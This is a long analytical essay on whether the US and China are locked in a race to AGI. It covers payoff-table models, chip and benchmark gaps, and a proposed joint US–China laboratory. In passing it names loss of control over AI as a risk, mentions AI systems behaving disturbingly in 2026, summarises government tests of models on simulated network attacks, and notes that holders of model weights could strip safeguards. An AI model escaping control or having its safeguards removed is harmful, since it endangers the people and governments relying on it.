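Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a series of payoff tables to argue against racing. They consider only national self-interest and begin with four assumptions they attribute to advocates of racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that it gives a decisive strategic advantage to whoever controls it, that a country's security depends on who controls it, and that a rival is racing or probably will. They then correct the payoffs one at a time. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order is meant to matter.

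| Version of the table | Both hold back (R) | Race alone (T) | Both race (P) | Hold back alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Doubt that first place brings dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | On the border |
| Add the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

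The first correction makes a mutual race worse, but each side still does better by racing, getting 4 rather than 3 if the other side holds back and 1 rather than 0 if the other side races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have granted all four assumptions up to this point, so their tables don't show that those assumptions defeat the case for racing.

The second correction reduces the reward for racing alone. Being one step ahead may not be enough for dominance. A country might need to reach level 30 while its rival is at level 15, and the rival can prevent such a gap by stealing models or sabotaging data centres. If the other side holds back, a country's reward is now 3 whether it races or not. But a country is still better off racing if the other side races, so a nervous government would race.

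Only the third correction produces a stag hunt, and it also changes what holding back means. In the first table, the two countries just don't hurry, but in the last one they also work together on safety and check each other's compliance, so they need a working agreement to get the 5 points.

Katzke and Futerman reach a stag hunt more directly. In their example, mutual restraint scores 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. They rate racing alone so low because a country that races by itself can still provoke an attack, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum left the payoff for racing alone at 4 when they added the dangers, although several of those dangers arise even when only one country races. Cutting it below 3 would have given them a stag hunt without casting doubt on the prize.

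Even in a stag hunt, each country has to decide how sure it must be that the other will hold back before doing so itself. Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough, because both sides have so much to lose from a race. With their numbers, holding back is the better bet if the chance that the other side also holds back is greater than one in nine. With the final numbers from *Against racing to AGI*, that chance has to be greater than one in three.

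But if domination by a rival is as terrible as advocates of racing say, holding back while the rival races should score far below 0. If it scores −50 in Katzke and Futerman's example, each side needs to be about 86% sure that the other will hold back too. The order of the payoffs is the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from the order alone how good the inspections must be.

### Leaders who see only the prize

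The case against racing depends on leaders knowing that superintelligence would be dangerous to its owner. A government can easily believe that superintelligence would be powerful, which is all the case for racing requires, without recognizing that danger. Rendall and colleagues say that the Trump administration has announced its aim of global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that it would do what its makers intend. Such leaders may think they are in a prisoner's dilemma even if they are in a stag hunt.

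Katzke and Futerman want governments on both sides to reach a shared understanding of the dangers, and they regard political will as a bigger obstacle than technology. Their argument is a good reply to the claim that the race is forced, since a race based on a mistake could end once leaders recognize it. It is a much weaker reply to the prediction that a race will happen, because leaders may not recognize the mistake in time. Under the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, even a serious accident would be unlikely to teach them, and the race would go on because the winner would still take everything.

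### Gambling to avoid defeat

Leaders may also understand the danger and race anyway. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compares unsafe AGI to a product with a 50% chance of exploding. No company would build such a product for an ordinary market, but a government might take the chance if it believed the alternative was certain defeat.

Katzke and Futerman accept that this can happen. In one of their examples, Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If Washington thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control, it goes ahead. Their solution is an agreement that lowers the chance of China building it. If that chance fell below 10%, Washington would do better to hold back.

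The algebra behind the "suicide region" in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* seems to show that even an enormous disaster wouldn't deter anyone. Let V be the prize, I the cost of deploying AGI, D the damage from a disaster and π (pi) the chance that the AGI is aligned. If the loser gets none of the prize, the two sides can expect:

- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

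Both payoffs contain the same disaster term, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. Leading is better by πV − I, however large D is. For example, if V is 100, I is 5, π is 50% and D is 1,000, the leader expects −455 and the follower −500. If D rises to 10,000, both do far worse, but leading is still better by 45. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that doesn't strike first may avoid the disaster altogether, so it has more reason to wait when the disaster would be worse.

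This comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody builds AGI, and it assumes that π is the same whoever leads. Yet in the same model, π rises with the time the leader spends on safety research. Suppose that America holds back, China feels less pressure, and the extra time raises π from 50% to 60%. Following now brings −400, compared with −455 for leading. The disaster no longer cancels out of the comparison, and the larger it is, the stronger the case for holding back. A country that hated being dominated might still race. If it counted domination as a loss of 100, on top of missing the prize, following would bring −460 and leading would again be slightly better.

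One way to stop the gamble is to change the payoffs, by making developers liable for unsafe AI or by forcing the winner to share the prize. But *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) points out that no world government exists to impose such rules on the United States and China, so it matters whether the two countries could restrain themselves out of self-interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

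### The careless rival

Fear of a disaster gives a country a reason to hurry if it thinks it is more careful than its rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and sets it at D × (π of one's own AGI − π of the rival's), where D is the size of the disaster and π is the probability that an AGI is aligned. With D still at 1,000, if Americans give their own AGI a 70% chance of being aligned and China's 50%, getting there first is worth an extra 200 points to them. The premium grows with D, so warnings about AI could lead the people who take them most seriously to race faster. The paper attributes this reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

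The belief that American laboratories are more careful may be partly right, since Anthropic's figures suggest that Chinese laboratories do less safety testing. But people in Beijing can reason the same way about American companies, and then both sides hurry. If hurrying cuts the American figure from 70% to 50%, the American advantage disappears. Even a more careful winner could provoke a war during the race or rule as a dictator afterwards.

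The country that trusts its own safety work could instead help its rival improve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that rivals develop safety techniques together. If that raised China's figure from 50% to 65%, the premium would fall from 200 to 50, and a Chinese win would be less dangerous for the world than it would have been otherwise. America wouldn't have to give up its lead first, so even people who want to win the race could support this.

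## The case that there is no single race to win

Aschenbrenner wants America to win the race, and Katzke and Futerman want to call it off, but all three assume that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate everyone else. Other writers doubt this. They think the United States and China are competing in several areas at once, with no finish line in any of them, and that a country gains more from using AI well than from having the best model for a few months.

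### What a winner would have to do

*The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), argues that AI has no endpoint like the Moon landing in the space race, because both countries keep adding capabilities and each can copy what the other builds. To win for good, a country would have to keep its rival from ever catching up. Arbel and Tokson see only three ways to do that: conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research and monitor it from then on, or threaten annihilation until it submits. Politicians who talk about winning rarely say they mean any of these, although Aschenbrenner describes how superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power.

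America's monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, as Graylin, a technology executive, notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written for the Asia Society. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, also expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if Americans reach superintelligence, unless the American advantage is large enough to decide matters immediately. Sam Roggeveen, who quotes Wang in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, adds that the race for the bomb did matter during the Second World War. In the Cold War, coming second or even fourth seems to have mattered much less. A short monopoly is most valuable to a country already fighting for survival and willing to use it.

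Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, expects the United States and China to lead in different areas. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he writes that American companies could keep their lead in advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread cheaper technology around the world and build AI into machines and factories. A country can lead in one race and trail in another. In the earlier *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five races, including one to bring AI into the economy and another to bring it into national security organizations.

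### How knowledge reaches the followers

In 2017 Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI later lost much of its own lead. In September 2024 it released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. The company said little about how o1 worked, but Arbel and Tokson think the release revealed the most important fact, that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

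Distillation also passes knowledge from American to Chinese companies. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax ran more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Graylin doubts that copying explains most Chinese progress, because researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. Knowledge also flows the other way, as when the American coding company Cursor built one of its models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

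Arbel and Tokson concede that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest computer chips, because both depend on factories and know-how that can't be learned from a paper. They treat AI as different, but AI runs on those chips, so China may learn how to build a model long before it has enough hardware to train and run it on the same scale.

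### Cheap models and the value of using them

If several companies sell nearly the same product, a company earns little from being slightly ahead. Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven American and Chinese models to build the same website for a fictional coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly. According to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), building the site cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $4.08 with a model from Alibaba. American companies can sell cheap AI too, since OpenAI's budget model cost $4.35.

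Models that do equally well on easy jobs, such as building a coffee shop's website, can differ a lot on hard ones. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model, but its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost weren't a problem. Many customers still pay for the best models. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

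Graylin thinks national power depends on how widely a country uses AI. China installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots. The American military can take more than a year to certify a model for classified work. When certification takes that long, a six-month lead in the laboratory gives the military little advantage. Reports suggest that it planned its recent operations in Iran with a Claude model that was 20 months old.

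Graylin also describes the rivalry as a stag hunt, with America chasing the stag (superintelligence) by itself while China catches hares (useful applications). But in a stag hunt nobody can catch the stag alone, so the comparison holds only if America cannot reach superintelligence alone, and advocates of racing believe it can.

### Who gains from talk of a race

AI companies have often warned about China when they wanted something from Washington. Transformer has collected many examples:

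- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, answering senators' questions after a privacy scandal, warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind China.
- In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
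- OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI plan, and tied it to every request, including one for looser copyright rules.

This is good evidence that companies used the story and that it suited them, but it doesn't show that they disbelieved the story or that it is false. The companies also draw opposite conclusions from it. Anthropic cites China as a reason to restrict chip sales, while Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology. Critics of the companies have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also financed two of the research organizations that shaped Biden's policy on China.

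Some people in the industry have changed their minds, or at least their emphasis. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recalls that Amodei warned in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". He later became a leading advocate of staying ahead. After AI systems behaved in disturbing ways in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all backed some kind of slowdown, which suggests that talk of a race was not only a way to avoid rules.

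### How far behind Chinese models are

In April 2026, Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reported the Stanford AI Index's finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead. Bloomberg analysts put the gap at 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). But CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, estimated in May that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

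Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. On a set of competition maths problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap almost vanishes when a test is too easy for both models. V4 Pro looked only two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose, whereas CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results.

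Stanford's 2.7% figure has a different problem. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) traces the figure to Arena, a website where people compare two answers and pick the better one, and gives the two models' ratings as 1,503 and 1,464. Such ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means very little. Under the usual formula, a 39-point lead means people prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time.

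Measuring the gap in months avoids some of this. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index. In May 2026 it estimated that open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from January to late May, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. When they instead required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months.

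Epoch's comparison of open-weight models includes some that aren't Chinese, such as Google's Gemma, and leaves out Chinese models that Alibaba offers only on its own servers. Still, most of the strongest open-weight models of early 2026, such as Kimi K2.6, were Chinese. Epoch also warns that the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and American companies don't release everything they have. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. Epoch had earlier found that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

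*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, looked only at hacking. Researchers gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and several longer attacks on simulated networks. One of these, a 32-step attack on a company, would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months before it. On the network attacks, it only matched a model released almost seven months before it. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

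AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has fewer of those tests. The simulated networks also have no defenders. The researchers didn't try to get the most out of the open-weight models, so they may have slightly underestimated what those models can do. They caution against drawing conclusions about anything other than hacking.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the next day Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) noted that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself had published. In government testing reported in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5.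 K3 did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

By late November the gap between American and Chinese models seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that it could reach nine months, because Washington had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips elsewhere in Asia and American companies had become better at blocking distillation. On one widely used index, Anthropic's best model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47, though a recent change of method had slightly lowered the Chinese scores. The nine-month figure is a forecast, while Epoch's latest comparison of an American and a Chinese model found a gap of six to seven months. Qian points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently put China behind, even as commentators kept saying it was catching up. A lag of about six months, perhaps somewhat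 more, fits most of these results.

### Chips and computing power

America's lead in compute is much larger than its lead in models. In January 2026 Kahl estimated that American companies had roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%. Later in the year 80,000 Hours put the American advantage at about 16 to one, though the two estimates may not measure the same things. Heffernan reports that Goldman Sachs expected the largest American cloud companies to make $764 billion of capital investments in 2026, compared with $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts.

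Distillation may explain why the US lead is only about six months. Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that 16 times the training compute would by itself give the US a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets China recover roughly half of that. If this is right, American companies can partly stop the leak that Arbel and Tokson consider so hard to stop.

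In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its second most powerful AI chip, the H200, to approved customers in China. By the spring, according to Graylin, remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that Nvidia hadn't sold any there. Beijing had required Chinese companies to get its approval before buying them. This makes sense if Beijing cares more about building its own chip industry than about reaching AGI as fast as possible. DeepSeek has been moving its software to Huawei's chips.

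### What China says it wants

Beijing's AI+ plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer notes. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and the Chinese term for AGI can also mean AI with many uses. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has also made no concerted effort to gather the country's chips into one large project, which a state-led attempt at AGI would probably need.

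Chinese companies have bolder aims. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In a speech in September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only the beginning and superintelligence as the goal. His roadmap has three stages: AI that learns from people, AI that acts on their behalf, and AI that improves itself and surpasses them. Money is a constraint, though. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists also think AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world, so they wouldn't rely only on larger language models.

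Beijing can change its priorities, and Graylin accepts that it can direct private companies when it thinks critical interests are at stake. China can also worry people in Washington without aiming for superintelligence, because an American pause will shrink the US lead if Chinese companies keep improving their products.

### Whether a lead of months could become decisive

The best objection to this case is Aschenbrenner's argument that if AI takes over the work of improving AI, progress could speed up so much that a lead of a few months becomes decisive.

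Suppose the follower always does what the leader did six months earlier. How far behind that puts it depends on how fast both are improving:

| Time it takes capability to double | Advantage of a leader six months ahead |
|---|---|
| Six months | 2 times |
| Three months | 4 times |
| One month | 64 times |

The leader's advantage grows only if progress keeps getting faster, and Arbel and Tokson doubt that it will for long. Multiplying a model's compute by a given factor tends to add a fixed amount to its performance, so each further gain takes more compute than the last. They expect hardware, factories and electricity to limit progress, and China is adding electricity supply faster than America. They expect China to catch up soon after its systems also start improving themselves.

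China might automate AI research too and still fall further behind. AI systems that do research have to run on chips, so a country with 16 times the compute could run many more of them. Rivals also could not distil a laboratory's best model if the laboratory kept it for its own research, though spies might still steal it.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and Kimi K3 was still well short of the best American models in July. But two companies made the jump in the same month, so neither had found a method it could keep to itself. Between January and May, the gap Epoch measured for open-weight models was only a month wider than its average for the previous three years, and the gap AISI measured in hacking had narrowed. The reported widening in the autumn seems to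 have more to do with chips and distillation than with AI that improves itself. None of these figures covers companies' internal models, where a runaway lead would probably appear first.

Even a temporary burst of progress could matter. Suppose the leader doubles its capability every month for six months and then hits a limit, and the follower does the same six months later. After a year they are level again, as Arbel and Tokson expect. But from the third month to the ninth, the leader is at least eight times as capable. Whether that counts as winning depends on what a country can do in half a year. It could attack computer networks almost at once, but building thousands of interceptors would take much longer, even with AI to design them. If its government expected to lose the advantage within months, it would have to decide quickly whether to use it, and the other side would know it was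 under that pressure.

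## The proposal for a joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib want the US and China to get powerful AI at the same time, through a joint laboratory, so that neither country feels pressure to use a short lead or to attack the country that has one. They first sketched the laboratory in March 2025, near the end of their article about the footrace, and published a separate article about it in April.

In April they argued for the laboratory by ruling out the alternatives:

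1. Racing is too dangerous.
2. Giving up advanced AI costs too much.
3. Promising to share it costs little, but neither country would believe the other's promise.
4. If the two countries jointly run the best laboratory in the world, both get its models without relying on a promise.

### Why not race, and why not disarm

Like Katzke and Futerman, Goldstein and Salib reject racing because they fear a preventive war and a loss of control. They also recall that during a break in talks in Geneva in 1985, Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether their countries could put aside their differences if aliens invaded the Earth, and Gorbachev eventually agreed that they could. Goldstein and Salib think AI puts the United States and China in a similar position. But unlike with an alien invasion, each government can hope to control its own AI and use it against the other, so a shared fear of AI won't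 necessarily make them allies.

The usual way to end an arms race is to agree on fewer arms. Under the New START treaty, for example, the United States and Russia agreed to halve their strategic nuclear missile launchers. Economists describe military spending as a choice between guns and butter. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend more on food, schools or hospitals, and its citizens lose nothing they would have used.

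With AI, military and civilian capabilities come from the same model. A system that can plan a cyberattack may also help to design a drug, so a country that gives it up to prevent attacks also loses that help. Goldstein and Salib expect the civilian uses to matter even more than the military ones, and they call disarmament "a nonstarter".

This is a good argument against giving up advanced AI for good. It is less convincing against a delay. Countries that agreed to build nothing more capable than today's models for two years would keep all the benefits of today's models and get the later benefits two years late. They would also save some of the enormous sums now going into data centres. Anyone who thinks that hurrying carries even a small chance of losing control might consider that a fair price. Goldstein and Salib go straight from racing to disarmament without considering the pacing that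 Amodei and others called for in 2026, so they haven't eliminated every alternative. (The two ideas are compatible, since a joint laboratory could also decide to go slowly.)

### Why not just share the models

An AI model is software, so America could send China a copy and still have the original, whereas giving China a missile would leave America with one fewer. A copy would let whichever country was behind catch up at once, so Goldstein and Salib conclude that no one would gain a decisive advantage from having the best AI.

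Goldstein and Salib call this sharing "effectively free", which is true of the copying. But the leader would lose its lead, and the company that built the model would lose much of what it had hoped to sell. Aschenbrenner wants America to have that lead, so for him the loss would be far too great. Sharing is a small sacrifice only for a government that has already decided it can accept not winning. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that making peace on AI means "giving up a shot at ruling the world".

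Even two governments that had decided this would have trouble trusting each other. Suppose America has a model that scores 10 on some scale of ability but gives China one that scores 8. China can test its copy for as long as it likes without learning that America kept a better one. China could also hold back its best model, and each government knows how tempting that would be.

Repeated dealings can sometimes give both sides a reason to keep an agreement. *IAEA Solution* (2022) models a deal in which countries share discoveries in return for restraint, and finds that it can hold without outside enforcement. But a country must detect cheating before it can respond, and a better AI model on a secret server is hard to detect.

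In a joint laboratory, each country would have its own researchers where the best models are made, so neither would have to wait for the other to hand anything over. Either country could still build a better model elsewhere, so the laboratory wouldn't remove all suspicion, but it would make checking easier. Each government would only have to find out whether anybody had a model better than the laboratory's own, whereas under a promise to share it would have to find out whether the other had handed over everything valuable.

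In March, Goldstein and Salib argued that this narrower check was feasible. They thought the most powerful models would need large, conspicuous industrial facilities, and they accepted that lesser laboratories could keep their secrets. They cited New START's inspections as a precedent but admitted that these broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

The proposal therefore depends on the laboratory staying the best in the world. If a private company in California overtakes it, both governments will own a share of the second-best AI, and America will be ahead again. A lead of a few weeks might not matter much, unless AI is by then improving itself very quickly.

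### What would keep the laboratory ahead

Goldstein and Salib would start by merging a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, including their staff, knowledge and intellectual property. Their example is a merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek into "OpenSeek". The new laboratory would begin near the front instead of spending years catching up, and the merger would turn two strong competitors into one. In March, Goldstein and Salib counted at least four American companies at the front before DeepSeek released R1, so OpenSeek would still compete with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

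To recruit the best researchers from both countries, the laboratory would offer the highest pay, the most impressive colleagues and the most computing power. Goldstein and Salib also expect its researchers to learn from one another. At Silicon Valley house parties, employees of rival companies let slip what they are working on, which is bad for their employers. Goldstein and Salib argue that such leaks would be useful in a joint laboratory, because whatever an American told a Chinese colleague would improve the shared models.

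American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries, including on AI safety, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Their governments have much less experience working together, and the two countries' presidents first discussed AI at a meeting in 2023.

Both governments would put their AI investments into the laboratory and use their regulatory powers to help it. Goldstein and Salib think it could quickly build up the world's largest stock of compute. They add that frontier AI may in any case become so expensive that only states can pay for it.

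So far private investors have kept paying. The biggest American cloud company is probably investing well over $100 billion in 2026, going by Goldman Sachs's forecast. Not all of that goes to AI, and the laboratory would have to outspend its strongest rival, not the whole industry. But it would need that money every year from two legislatures or budget offices, each of which might suspect the other of paying too little.

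### One model, two versions

The laboratory would train one base model, a general model that has learned from a huge amount of data, and then fine-tune it separately for each country. Fine-tuning shapes how a model behaves by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Goldstein and Salib want the American and Chinese versions to fit each country's politics and values.

This way, the two governments would not have to agree on how a model should answer questions about Taiwan or the Communist Party, and each would have something to offer its own public. But some disagreements would come up earlier, because the choice of data for the base model affects what information it contains and how it describes the world. Chinese officials might not want a model trained on accounts of the Tiananmen Square massacre, even if later training stopped it from mentioning the massacre.

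Fine-tuning can also make a model better at particular jobs. If the Chinese army tuned its version for finding submarines and the American army didn't, the two countries could end up with quite different military abilities despite sharing a base model. Goldstein and Salib don't say whether each government would receive the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, or would only use it on the laboratory's computers. A government with the parameters could change the model freely, including by removing its safeguards, while a government without them would depend on a laboratory that its rival helped to run.

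### Splitting the compute

Goldstein and Salib describe the equal split of inference compute (the computing power used to run trained models) as perhaps the most ambitious part of their plan. They include it because a country gains little from owning a brilliant model if it can run only a few copies.

Suppose two countries have the same AI model, and each copy needs ten chips to run. A country with a million chips can run 100,000 copies, while a country with 100 chips can run ten. If a job such as searching a rival's software for weaknesses would take a single copy 100,000 days, and the copies can divide the work evenly, the first country would finish in a day and the second would need 10,000 days, or more than 27 years.

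Goldstein and Salib use the gap of 10,000 to one to make their point, but 80,000 Hours estimates that America's real advantage in compute is about 16 to one. At that ratio, China could do the same work in 16 days, which is still a long time if the US has already found the weaknesses and begun to use them.

The proposal doesn't specify which chips the two countries would split. Suppose America has 16 units of compute, China has one, and the laboratory buys four more.

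| What the countries split | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before the laboratory) | 16 | 1 | 16 to 1 |
| Only the laboratory's chips | 18 | 3 | 6 to 1 |
| All the chips in both countries | 10.5 | 10.5 | 1 to 1 |

Splitting only the laboratory's chips would leave America far ahead, so if Goldstein and Salib want real equality, the split must also include chips owned by companies such as Google and Microsoft. America would then lose about a third of its compute, and China's would grow more than tenfold. This would be the reverse of American export controls, as Goldstein and Salib knew. In March, they presented the laboratory as a very different approach from restricting China's access to chips.

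The plan looked fairer just after R1, when many people thought China had caught up. With China behind in both models and chips, Washington would contribute more than Beijing for an equal share. It might still agree if it feared war or loss of control enough, but a less equal split would be easier to accept and may still prevent domination. If America had three chips for every two in China, it would finish the job above in a day and China would take a day and a half, a difference that seems unlikely to decide a war.

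### What the proposal leaves open

Goldstein and Salib wrote in March that many details remained and that they didn't "pretend to have all the answers". They did suggest that an American and a Chinese chief executive could run the laboratory together, that the two countries could have equal control over it, and that each could take an equal share of the profits through taxes. The April article leaves out even these details. Between them, the two articles leave several large questions unanswered:

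- Who would own the laboratory? Taxing its profits suggests a private company, while putting both governments' AI budgets into it suggests a public one. American companies have set up joint ventures in China to reach customers and hire local talent, and foreign companies in some industries, such as insurance, must have a Chinese partner. But those ventures have ordinary commercial aims, and they offer little guidance on a company that belongs partly to two rival governments.
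- Where would it be? The host country could seize the chips and the models if the partnership broke down. If the chips were split between the two countries, each could keep its half, and neither could take back what it had given the other.
- Who would be in command? Two chief executives with equal power can block each other, and someone has to decide what happens when they do.
- What could the armed forces do with the models? Both militaries would presumably need them, because the plan is meant to preserve the balance of power. It isn't clear whether the laboratory would do military work itself or leave it to each army.
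- What would happen to the other AI companies? Governments could buy them out, limit their compute, or let them carry on and hope that the laboratory stayed ahead. Their shareholders would probably fight the first two.
- What would other countries get? Europe and India might see the laboratory as two superpowers taking control of the technology together. It would also need advanced chips from Taiwan, whose status the two partners dispute.

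They also don't say who would decide to release a model or to stop work on a dangerous one, which could matter more than any other detail. Suppose each government's experts would recognise a dangerous model 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If both governments must agree to a release, a dangerous model is released only when both miss the danger, which happens 4% of the time. That rises to 36% if either government can release a model alone.

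Requiring both governments to approve a model looks much safer, but it would slow the laboratory down. If each side independently objects to one safe model in ten, together they will hold up 19% of safe models. A government could also withhold its consent to get its way on something else, such as tariffs. Every delay would give outside companies a chance to overtake the laboratory, and its caution would not protect anyone from their models.

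A rule for halting work raises the same difficulty. The more cautious government decides how fast the laboratory goes if either one can stop a training run, while the less cautious one decides if both must agree to stop it.

### What others, and the authors, have said since

The April article seems to have received no detailed published reply. Its likely supporters have generally proposed much less. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the two governments to discuss cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable AI systems. But they would exclude export controls and access to American models from the talks, and a joint laboratory needs concessions on both. They also prefer an exchange of technical advice to anything resembling an arms-control deal.

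In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht criticises plans for international AI organisations in general, including one modelled on Intelsat, the body that countries set up to share communications satellites. He thinks many people who care about AI safety mistake the problem for one of coordination, and he doubts that a "wake-up call" will change governments' minds, because policymakers are getting used to rapid progress in AI. Goldstein and Salib wrote that coordination would be difficult "even if" the two countries woke up to the foolishness of racing, and they designed the laboratory for that stage. If Leicht is right, the two countries may never reach it, so the problems described above may never arise.

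In July 2025 Salib wrote on Bluesky that Trump's AI plan had "some good stuff" but that an arms race with China was a mistake. He also announced a new paper with Goldstein on a game-theoretic way to avoid such a race.

Salib has also argued that nationalizing AI would do more harm than good, according to a summary on AI Frontiers' author page, *Peter N. Salib*. He would instead give governments narrower powers, such as taxing AI companies and pausing their work. This position fits the March version of the laboratory, with its shared taxes, better than the April version, with its pooled public money. A power to pause would also partly answer the question of who can halt a model, at least within one country.

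His more recent work suggests a change of approach. LawAI's profile page, *Prof Peter N. Salib*, lists an October 2026 commentary called "How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing". The title suggests a deal that uses trade as leverage to slow AI down, the kind of option left out of the April 2025 argument.

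## When restraint is rational: formal models and simulation games

Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory is meant to make coming second in the race almost as good as coming first. A country would then have less reason to race alone. How much less depends on the size of the prize and the danger, and on how much racing improves a country's odds of winning. Game theorists have built several models that relate these quantities. In all of them, a purely selfish player can do better by holding back if the danger is great enough, but the level of danger required differs between models.

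### The gain from racing alone

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two identical countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Each chooses once, without knowing what the other will do. (An older model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman takes the race for granted and asks how much safety the competitors give up.)

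In the model, exactly one country builds AGI first. It gets A, and the other gets B, the benefit of using AGI that somebody else developed. If both go at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the cautious country still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either speeds up, both lose c, which accounts for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

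A country that speeds up alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Winning is worth A − B more than losing. So, before counting the danger, its gain from speeding up is

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If g is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If g is smaller than c, Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game, which with these payoffs is a stag hunt. Despite the title of their report, the prisoner's dilemma is only one of two possible games.

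Abraham and colleagues don't put numbers into their formulas, so here are some invented ones. Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. Then g is 0.2 × 80 = 16, and the game depends on c:

| Danger | Both hold back (R) | Race alone (T) | Both race (P) | Hold back alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | 60 | 66 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c = 20 | 60 | 56 | 40 | 24 | Stag hunt |

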